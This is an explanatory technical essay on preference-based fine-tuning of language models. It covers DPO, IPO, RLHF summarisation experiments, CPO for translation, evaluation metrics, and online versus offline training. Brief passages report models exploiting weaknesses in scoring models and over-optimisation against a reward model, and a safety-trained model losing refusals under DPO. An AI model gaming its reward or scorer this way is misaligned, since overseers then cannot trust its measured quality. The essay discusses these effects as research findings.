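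A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected answer's probability can also lower the preferred answer's if the two are similar. If the model instead stored a separate adjustable number for every answer, an update on one comparison would always raise the preferred answer's probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the problem to the similarity between the two answers.

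A made-up example with one-word answers shows the mechanism. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and it stores another list for each token. To find how likely a token is to come next, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the totals for all tokens into probabilities. Suppose each list has two entries, and the stored lists are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". When "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", which is (−1, 1).

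| Token | Change in total | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Never | −3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +3 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The update made "No" 39 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times, as the loss requires. But both words express a negative, and subtracting one list from the other removes most of what they share, leaving a difference that points towards "Yes".

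Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They gave each model a statement and asked for a one-word answer on whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The drop is sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes".

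The same problem can occur with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

Developers can also change the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability higher. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such change and shows, in theory and in experiments, that it narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Models trained this way still did better than those trained with DPO on a test of conversation and in a comparison of win rates.

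### When the judges are unanimous

Suppose C had won all 100 comparisons with A. With no defeats to fit, a larger lead would always reduce the loss. The best-fitting lead would be infinite, and the optimal policy would never write A. The KL penalty could not prevent this at any $\beta$, since infinity divided by any $\beta$ is still infinity.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this is likely to happen with real datasets. If each judge has an 80% chance of preferring an answer, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time. Most pairs in the summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues had only one label, so their labels could not show any disagreement. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model never fits such labels perfectly, which keeps its scores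 finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, although developers can still stop training early.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the score with the probability of winning. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the competing answers:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

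The earlier derivation still applies, with an answer's average win rate against $\mu$ in place of its score. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

Switching from Bradley-Terry scores to IPO also changes how much each improvement counts. The gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, which rises steeply near certainty. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds 2.31 points to an answer's lead, slightly more than the 2.20 points added by raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO counts the change in win rate itself, so the first improvement is worth 0.009 and the second 0.4. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can handle judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes.

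Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers that are equally likely at the start, one of which always beats the other. DPO ends up giving only the winner, whatever the value of $\beta$. Under IPO, the average win rate is 0.75 for the winner and 0.25 for the loser, because each answer is compared with a copy of itself half the time, which counts as a tie. The winner's final probability is $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 for $\beta = 10$.

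For the three summaries, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and opponents drawn from what people write gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.31 and 0.63. The Bradley-Terry scores gave similar probabilities with $\beta = 0.5$, so the same $\beta$ has a different effect in the two methods. The result also depends on the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates their role from that of the starting model.

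Like DPO, IPO can train on comparisons directly. Each comparison supplies two targets for the gap in log-ratios: $1/\beta$ when it counts as a win for the preferred answer, and 0 when it counts as a defeat for the other. The squared error is smallest halfway between them:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

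DPO's loss keeps falling as an unbeaten answer's lead grows, whereas IPO's loss rises once the lead passes the target. Azar and colleagues checked this in simulations with three or four possible answers and ten random seeds, but did not test language models. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO converged on it for every $\beta$ they tried, while a strong penalty kept IPO near the starting policy.

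Training towards a fixed target can leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target is to multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by $e$. If judges unanimously prefer C to A, the ratio of C to A rises from 1:6 to about 1:2.2. The loss is then zero, but the policy still writes A more than twice as often as C. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the order stays wrong whenever the starting model favours the rejected answer by a factor of more than $e^{1/(2\beta)}$.

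Like DPO, IPO does not directly control the absolute probability of each answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits how far the ratio between two answers' probabilities can move from its starting value, but not how far each probability can move. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-word experiments with IPO, the preferred word again lost probability, sometimes to words with the opposite meaning.

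## Experiments in summarisation and translation

If comparisons are a better training target than references, people should prefer a model trained on comparisons even to a much larger one trained on references. Stiennon and colleagues tested this in 2020 on Reddit summaries, using feedback-trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Summaries of Reddit posts

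The labelers compared summaries from several sources, including the posters and models fine-tuned on the posters' summaries. As the project went on, the team also sent them summaries from the newest policies, and trained each new reward model on all the choices collected so far. In about 28,000 of the final dataset's 64,832 comparisons, the labelers judged the reference summary, written by the poster, against another summary.

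Reinforcement learning needs no written summaries, so the team could use 287,790 posts for that stage, more than twice as many as for supervised fine-tuning. These included posts whose summaries they had rejected as too short, too long or too profane.

They set $\beta$ to 0.05, which let the policy move far from the starting model. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence between the two reached 14, so the policy's summaries were typically about 1.2 million times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. Over a 40-token summary, that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

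Labelers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that was fine-tuned only with supervised learning. They preferred the larger feedback model's summaries about 70% of the time. Two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time, so even a clearly better model would lose some comparisons.

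A model that sampled its summaries from exactly the same distribution as the posters' would win 50% of the time. Better imitation could therefore have raised the supervised model's win rate from 43% to about 50%, but probably not to 61%.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. The larger feedback model received a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, about twice the rate for the posters' own summaries.

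### The effect of length

A longer summary can cover more, and the feedback models had learned to write summaries near the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this helped them, Stiennon's team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which policies had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger feedback model's estimated win rate against the posters fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

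The regression assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, but a more direct check supports its conclusion. The larger feedback model beat the supervised model at every summary length. Some of the length effect may also not be a distortion, because the summary of the beach post that mentioned the bicycles and the nerves had to be longer than the one that left them out.

Copying does not explain the result either. Word pairs that appear in the same order in the post made up 46% of the larger feedback model's summaries and 49% of its supervised counterpart's.

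### From Reddit to the news

The team then had the Reddit models summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model with no fine-tuning, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model trained on Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |
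| 6.7B model trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model trained on news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news references themselves | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model fine-tuned on Reddit references scored slightly lower on news than one with no fine-tuning. A model trained on Reddit comparisons scored almost the same as one trained on news references, though its summaries were only a little over half as long. One plausible reason is that the first model learned how Reddit users write, whereas the second learned something about summaries in general. The reward model also transferred to news, agreeing with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of summaries, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

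As the last row of the table shows, labelers rated the first three sentences of a news article well above its reference summary. The opening sentences were still slightly ahead after a length adjustment, at 5.68, so a model that imitated the references perfectly would score lower than one that copied those sentences. The researchers suspected a mistake and looked at 143 cases. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 references, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally "highlights" on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

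### Overlap with a reference as a measure of quality

Researchers had long used references to grade summaries as well as to train models. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts how many of the words and short phrases in a reference also appear in the summary. Stiennon's team drew pairs of summaries from a single model and checked how often each of several measures gave a higher score to the summary that a labeler preferred, which would happen half the time by chance.

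| Measure | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Log-probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 54% | 47% |

ROUGE scores were slightly correlated with labelers' choices between the weaker model's summaries, but not with their choices between summaries from the better model, which was trained on human feedback. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on the better model's summaries, probably because the two in a pair were closer in quality, and this accounts for some of the drop. But the reward model still predicted labelers' choices on those pairs better than chance.

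The last row tests the objective of supervised fine-tuning. A summary's log-probability under the supervised model measures how well the summary fits what the model learned from the posters, and it predicted labelers' choices poorly. Log-probability also favours shorter summaries, because every extra token lowers it. Among pairs of summaries from the supervised model, the shorter one had the higher log-probability about 74% of the time.

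The team also tried optimising for ROUGE. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then did the same with the reward model's score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a much lower quality, although optimising too much against a reward model eventually made summaries worse too.

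### What the Reddit experiment left open

Each policy began as a supervised model, so the 61% comes from training on references and then on comparisons. The experiment can't show what training on comparisons alone would achieve.

More money and care also went into the comparisons than into the reference summaries. Reddit users had written their summaries for free, at the end of posts that readers could see in full. The labelers judged how well a summary would serve someone who could not see the post. They worked from detailed instructions, received regular feedback, and spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required paying the same people to spend the same time writing summaries, then training a model on those, which they considered too expensive. Better references might have closed part of the gap between 43% and 61%,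 but nobody on the project could say how much.

The graders also came from the same group of labelers who supplied the training comparisons. This is reasonable if their judgment defines a good summary, but it means the feedback models were trained to satisfy the group that later graded them.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared two summarisation systems trained with reinforcement learning that differed only in the source of the reward. One system's reward was overlap with a reference summary, measured by ROUGE. The other's came from a reward model trained on crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained the reward model to predict which summary in each pair was rated higher, which worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly. The learned reward's rank correlation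 with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE.

Both rewards were tested on a summarisation system that picks sentences from an article and then rewrites them. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
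| Learned from human ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The system that scored higher on overlap produced the summaries that people liked less. The difference was statistically significant, though the sample was only twenty articles. The rewards affected only which sentences the system picked, because the rewriting component was trained only on references. That component made its own mistakes. In one article, Pacquiao promised to be on time after Mayweather had turned up late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

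The 2022 InstructGPT experiment addressed a different weakness of the Reddit study by using references that contractors wrote for the purpose. Its best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on references, so this result measures the combined effect of references and comparisons. The full ranking is more informative. Labelers rated GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the models trained on references, and the models trained on both references and comparisons highest. Comparisons therefore added something to purpose-written references, though the team did not spend equal amounts on the two kinds of label.

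### References that score below the model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argue that references limit translation models too. Improving on references through comparisons looks harder in translation than in summarisation, because professional translators write the references and a sentence has fewer good translations than a post has good summaries.

The researchers started with ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human translations. They had it and GPT-4 translate 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a widely used collection of human translations. Two models trained to predict human ratings, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then graded the outputs and the human reference translations, comparing each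 with the source sentence alone.

For translation into English, XCOMET scored the references at 88.8 on average, ALMA's translations at 92.7 and GPT-4's at 94.7. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's translation above the reference for 73% of sentences. For translation out of English, XCOMET scored the references slightly higher than either model's translations, at 94.4 compared with 93.1 for ALMA and 94.2 for GPT-4.

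The two directions may differ because the English sentences in FLORES-200 are originals, which professional translators put into the other languages. The English "reference" for a Chinese sentence is therefore the text the Chinese was translated from, and it doesn't reflect anything the translator added or changed.

Xu's team gave "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference translation. ALMA and GPT-4 both spell out the abbreviation as the Provisional Electoral Council, as the Chinese source does. Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the reference means that this was the fifth such council during his presidency. The Chinese sentence, however, means that Martelly had been selected for the council five times, and both models translated this mistake faithfully. A scoring model that compares translations only with the Chinese would rate both above the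 reference, although only the reference is true.

### Better targets or contrast

Xu's team used the scores to build a training set. Each source sentence had three candidate translations: the reference, ALMA's and GPT-4's. The candidate with the highest average score from the two scoring models became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The team left out the middle one. The rejected translation was often good, with only a small omission or mistake.

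Their training method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{CPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the starting model, which saves the memory and time needed to run a second model. DPO gives every pair the same weight when training begins, whereas this term gives more weight to pairs in which the model already assigns a higher probability to the rejected translation. Xu's team justify removing the starting model by proving that the simplified loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss that replaces the starting model with an ideal policy that always writes the preferred translation.

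The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translation. It counteracts the tendency of DPO-style losses to let the preferred answer become less likely.

Removing the first term leaves supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations. Comparing the two methods therefore separates the benefit of better targets from the benefit of contrasting them with rejected translations. The table gives average scores over the five languages.

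| Training | Into English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Out of English: KIWI-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.74 | 81.50 | 92.76 | 82.66 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 88.40 | 81.99 | 92.54 | 82.42 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 81.36 | 92.25 | 82.07 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 82.43 | 94.05 | 85.74 |

In translation into English, training on better targets alone produced about 70% of CPO's gain on XCOMET and about half of its gain on KIWI-XXL. Czech and Icelandic accounted for three quarters of the XCOMET improvement from better targets. In translation out of English, better targets did not help, and the whole gain came from adding the contrast between better and worse translations. These results fit the reference scores, which were well below the models' scores where replacing the references helped and about the same where there was little to gain.

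The contrastive term alone was also not enough. DPO, which has no supervised term, slightly lowered every average, and CPO without its supervised term did worse than the full version. Adding the supervised term to DPO clearly improved it, so the supervised term that Xu's team added matters at least as much as the contrastive term they simplified.

The rejected translations also had to be realistic. In one test, the team replaced each of them with a copy of the preferred translation, deleting words at random and swapping neighbouring words. The average XCOMET score for translations out of English dropped from 94.05 to 92.80, almost exactly the starting model's score. A model that already translates well seldom produces scrambled sentences, so it has little to learn from avoiding them.

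Some of these differences are small. Xu's team quote estimates of how often people would agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. The estimate is a little under 70% for the 0.71-point XCOMET gap between CPO and supervised fine-tuning in translation into English, and nearly 85% for the 1.51-point gap in translation out of English. Such estimates may be too high when the metric was also used to choose the training data.

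Xu's team had only about 1,600 pairs in which a human evaluator had picked a clear winner between Google Translate and GPT-4, from English into German or Chinese. Adding these pairs to the training set raised the average XCOMET score for translation out of English by 0.10 and lowered the average into English by 0.15. The team suggest that the evaluators may have been biased, and mention cases in which an evaluator chose Google's translation although the researchers thought GPT-4's was better. But the evaluators may have had good reasons, and 1,600 pairs are few compared with the 20,000 that the scoring models labelled.

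### Scoring with and without references

The same two models chose the training pairs and graded the results, so CPO might have taught ALMA to score well with those models without improving its translations. Xu and colleagues considered this possibility and offered several replies.

Retraining the model on pairs chosen by only one of the scoring models produced similar gains on the other. With pairs chosen by KIWI-XXL alone, the average XCOMET score for translation from English was 93.97, compared with 94.09 for pairs chosen by XCOMET. BLEURT, a metric from a different family that does use references, also rose by about one point in each direction. The gains are therefore not due to a quirk of a single scoring model, but they could still reflect a weakness that several such models share.

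They also argue, less convincingly, that metric bias can't easily explain CPO's gain, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO used the same metric-chosen data and sometimes lowered the metric. But we can learn little about how CPO raised the score from less effective methods that failed to raise it.

BLEU, the translation counterpart of ROUGE, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with its reference. In translation out of English, CPO lowered the average BLEU score from 31.87 to 27.03, but raised the score on COMET-22, a learned metric that also uses the reference, from 87.00 to 87.74. Xu's team conclude that BLEU is out of date for strong models, because a good translation can be worded in many ways. They cite a competition system that scored 64.14 on BLEU from Czech into English, about 17 points above GPT-4. The same system scored lower than GPT-4 on XCOMET, and they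 suspect that its training data closely resembled the test data.

A metric based on overlap with reference translations penalises improvement when the model's translations are better than the references. A metric without references can reward a model for exploiting any weaknesses in the scoring models. A falling BLEU score could therefore mean that the translations have improved or that the model is exploiting the scoring models, and only people who read the translations can tell which.

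Xu's team used human raters only for translation from Chinese into English. Four bilingual speakers each rated translations of 100 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced each translation. The average was 4.86 for the starting model and 5.16 for the CPO model. The CPO translation was better for 37.5% of the sentences and worse for 22.2%, and the two tied on the rest.

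This is good evidence that the translations improved in that direction. But the raters never saw the model trained only on better targets, which had also gained on both metrics from Chinese into English, so their ratings don't show whether contrast helped. No one rated translations out of English, where contrast seemed to matter most and overlap fell furthest.

### A second test and the linguists' verdict

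In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists rate five translation systems, including Xu's CPO model, ALMA-13B-R. One linguist per translation direction rated translations of 200 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.98 | 79.12 |
| Google Translate | 86.87 | 79.85 |
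| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.53 | 69.12 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 84.96 | 66.02 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 83.32 | 68.66 |

The differences between systems were not significant from English to German. From Chinese to English, GPT-4 and Google Translate were significantly better than the others, and ALMA-13B-R came last. Xu's team had reported higher XCOMET scores for ALMA-13B-R than for TowerInstruct in both directions on the same competition's test set. On the previous year's test set, ALMA-13B-R had scored less than half a point below GPT-4 from Chinese to English.

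Only one linguist rated each translation direction, and up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences had problems, so the ratings are weak evidence for a ranking. They still cast doubt on the claim that ALMA matched GPT-4 after CPO, but they don't contradict the claim that CPO improved ALMA, because the linguists did not rate the original model.

Agrawal's team then checked how often a metric's top choice among the five translations was also one of the linguist's top choices. The average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, which Xu's team used to choose their pairs, succeeded 45.5% of the time from English to German and 46.6% from Chinese to English. Linguists often gave several translations the same top score, so a random pick would have succeeded roughly a quarter of the time from English to German and well over a third from Chinese to English. Always picking Google's translation would have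 beaten the metrics from Chinese to English, succeeding more than 50% of the time.

COMET, which uses references, did no worse at finding the best translation, succeeding 50.5% of the time from English to German and 47.1% from Chinese to English. But its scores had a weaker rank correlation with the Chinese-to-English ratings, 0.21 against 0.38 for the two reference-free models. The case for evaluation without references is therefore weaker for strong systems than Xu's results suggest, and labels from scoring models are a noisy substitute for human comparisons.

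Agrawal and colleagues nonetheless used scoring models to build a training set, because human ratings were too expensive to collect at scale. They used up to six systems to translate about 18,000 sentences in 18 translation directions, and paired the best and worst translations of each sentence according to two versions of XCOMET. They then trained TowerInstruct-7B on these pairs in several ways and tested it on German, Russian and Chinese. In the table, chrF measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference in short character sequences. The last column shows how often the model gave the translation the linguist rated best a higher probability than the one rated worst.

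| Training | Out of English: XCOMET | Out of English: chrF | Into English: XCOMET | Into English: chrF | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.32 | 52.25 | 88.77 | 58.87 | 53.25% |
| SFT on preferred translations | 85.11 | 53.29 | 89.16 | 59.30 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 86.14 | 49.90 | 89.73 | 58.34 | 59.50% |
| DPO plus SFT | 86.37 | 52.42 | 89.60 | 59.43 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 86.43 | 52.95 | 89.70 | 59.62 | 59.50% |

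On XCOMET, as before, better targets alone raised scores for translation into English but not out of it, while adding contrast raised them further in both directions. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. CPO also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in both directions on MetricX, which was not used to choose the pairs.

Two results differ from those of Xu's team. DPO by itself raised XCOMET scores, though it reduced overlap with the references. CPO raised both XCOMET scores and overlap, so training on comparisons need not greatly reduce overlap.

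Only the last column rests on human judgment. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations raised agreement with the linguists by 5.25 percentage points, and CPO raised it by 6.25. Each figure is based on at most 400 sentences, which gives a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so the extra point from CPO's contrastive training could easily be chance.

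## Whether the gain comes from the labels or from the training method

SFT and RLHF differ in both their labels and their training method. SFT raises the likelihood of reference answers, whereas RLHF uses comparisons to train the policy on answers it has just generated. When people prefer an RLHF model to an SFT model, either difference could be the reason, so the table separates them.

| Label | Likelihood on fixed data | Reinforcement on the model's own samples |
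|---|---|---|
| References | SFT | Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations |
| Comparisons | DPO | RLHF |

DPO uses the same kind of training as SFT: it maximises the likelihood of its labels, which are choices that judges have already made. SFT and RLHF differ in both the label and the training method, so an experiment that compares only those two can't show what the label contributed. Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison, but without reference answers that cost as much as the preference labels, which a fair test would have needed.

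A commentator on an internet forum argued in 2020 that the Reddit project had combined two almost unrelated ideas. The first was to train a model to predict human choices, which is ordinary supervised learning, and the second was to train a language model to maximise a score for a whole text, which could come from any source. The commentator thought the second idea, the change of objective, was more notable, but that the results did not show how much each had contributed. The commentator also doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", an annotator could mark "Canada", and training could lower the probability of that word.

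The change of objective can't explain all of the gain. Böhm and colleagues trained both of their summarisation systems with reinforcement learning, yet people rated the one whose reward came from human judgments above the one rewarded for overlap with references, so the source of the score must matter. But there are better ways to use a reference than counting shared words.

### Reinforcement learning from references

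Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise it. For a language model, the examples are reference answers. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, and reinforcement learning can minimise the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$. The reverse is hard to minimise because nobody knows $p(y \mid x)$ for a given text.

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual way round this. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell people's answers from the policy's. With equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives an answer this probability of being human:

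$$D(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

The log-odds of $D$ then equal the missing ratio, and they can serve as the reward:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

In the earlier example, people write summaries A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the policy writes all three equally often, the rewards are 0.59 for A, −0.11 for B and −1.20 for C. The policy therefore learns to write A more often, even though judges like it least. Training settles when the policy matches the writers' proportions, at which point every reward is zero.

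A policy that can match the writers' distribution learns the same distribution under SFT and this kind of reinforcement learning. The method matters when the policy can't match it, because SFT then spreads probability over too many texts, while minimising the reverse divergence concentrates it on too few. With either method, the policy can't learn that C is the best summary, because the references don't contain that information. It has to come from a judge, or from an assumption about which differences between texts are improvements.

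In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) had GPT-4 write reference answers to prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, then fine-tuned small models on them. They also trained a discriminator to score answers. A discriminator trained to tell GPT-4's answers from a small model's might only learn GPT-4's turns of phrase, so they trained theirs to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from those of the same model before fine-tuning. Ideally, its score for an answer is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. This is high for answers that fine-tuning made more likely, so choosing high-scoring answers pushes the model further in the direction the reference answers had already moved it.

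They then drew many answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. They repeated this using scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Matchup | Harmlessness: won / tied / lost | Helpfulness: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from references against SFT alone | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
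| Reward from comparisons against SFT alone | 49% / 26% / 25% | 94% / 4% / 2% |
| Reward from references against reward from comparisons | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |

Scoring and selecting the model's own samples brought a large gain over SFT without any preference comparisons. A good part of the gain that people credit to preference labels may therefore come from the training method. However, the test favours references, because GPT-4 both wrote them and judged the outcome, while Anthropic's annotators supplied the comparisons. Best-of-N selection also leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so the experiment only approximates the case in the top right cell of the table.

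### The same comparisons, with and without new samples

Along the bottom row, theory says that the training method should make no difference. Swamy and colleagues prove this for the case in which the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ is the policy whose implicit score best fits the comparisons, so DPO would find it. A reward model with the same range of functions would fit the comparisons best with this score, up to a constant $c$:

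$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under $\hat r$. By the formula for the optimum, this is:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta} = \frac{e^{c/\beta}}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \hat\pi(y)$$

The constant cancels against $Z$, so RLHF arrives at the same policy that DPO finds directly. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover, but it assumes that both procedures find their exact optimum and that the policy class contains it. For references, Swamy and colleagues similarly prove that a variant of SPIN, a method that contrasts references with the model's own samples, makes the same updates on average as SFT.

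Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model can't contain more information about the judges than the comparisons it was trained on, and its score for a new sample isn't a new human judgment.

The team then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained one policy with ordinary, offline DPO on the human comparisons, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same SFT checkpoint. For online DPO, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Both DPO runs used the same loss, settings and number of training steps, so only the pairs differed.

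Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and three repetitions of each run. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the team varied the number of human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and helped more than a second pass through the human comparisons. The policy also improved on the training objective, so GPT-4o's biases as a judge don't explain the result.

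### Five explanations that fell short

One explanation is that feedback on a model's own samples is more useful than feedback on other text. Swamy's team object that this doesn't explain why it would be more useful, since the feedback came from a model trained only on the original comparisons.

Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting model on answers outside the dataset. This probably contributes to the gap, but in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close it, and methods with no such constraint did well on several benchmarks. Both versions of DPO in the experiment also used the same regulariser.

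Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the training data for online DPO but barely changed the win rate. This counts against the idea that extra samples make the search for a good policy easier even if they contain no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. If that were the explanation, adding more samples should have raised the win rate further.

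Reward models might also make better use of varied data, such as the Reddit comparisons, which include summaries from many models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset using only the SFT model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred ones. Online DPO still improved on the offline policy.

The remaining rival explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately than policies do. The experiments supported the claim about accuracy. A separate reward model identified the preferred answer more accurately than a policy used as a scorer, and DPO's implicit score was the least accurate. The order was the same when the team used each scorer for best-of-N selection. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that a separately trained preference model classifies newly generated answers better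 than DPO's implicit one. But the reward model was already more accurate on comparisons like those it had trained on, which an advantage on unfamiliar answers does not explain.

### Why a scorer may be easier to learn

The explanation Swamy and colleagues kept starts from the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. For example, someone can check whether a summary mentions the first date without being able to write a good summary. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, a reward model can learn a simple scoring rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but are not best under any simple rule.

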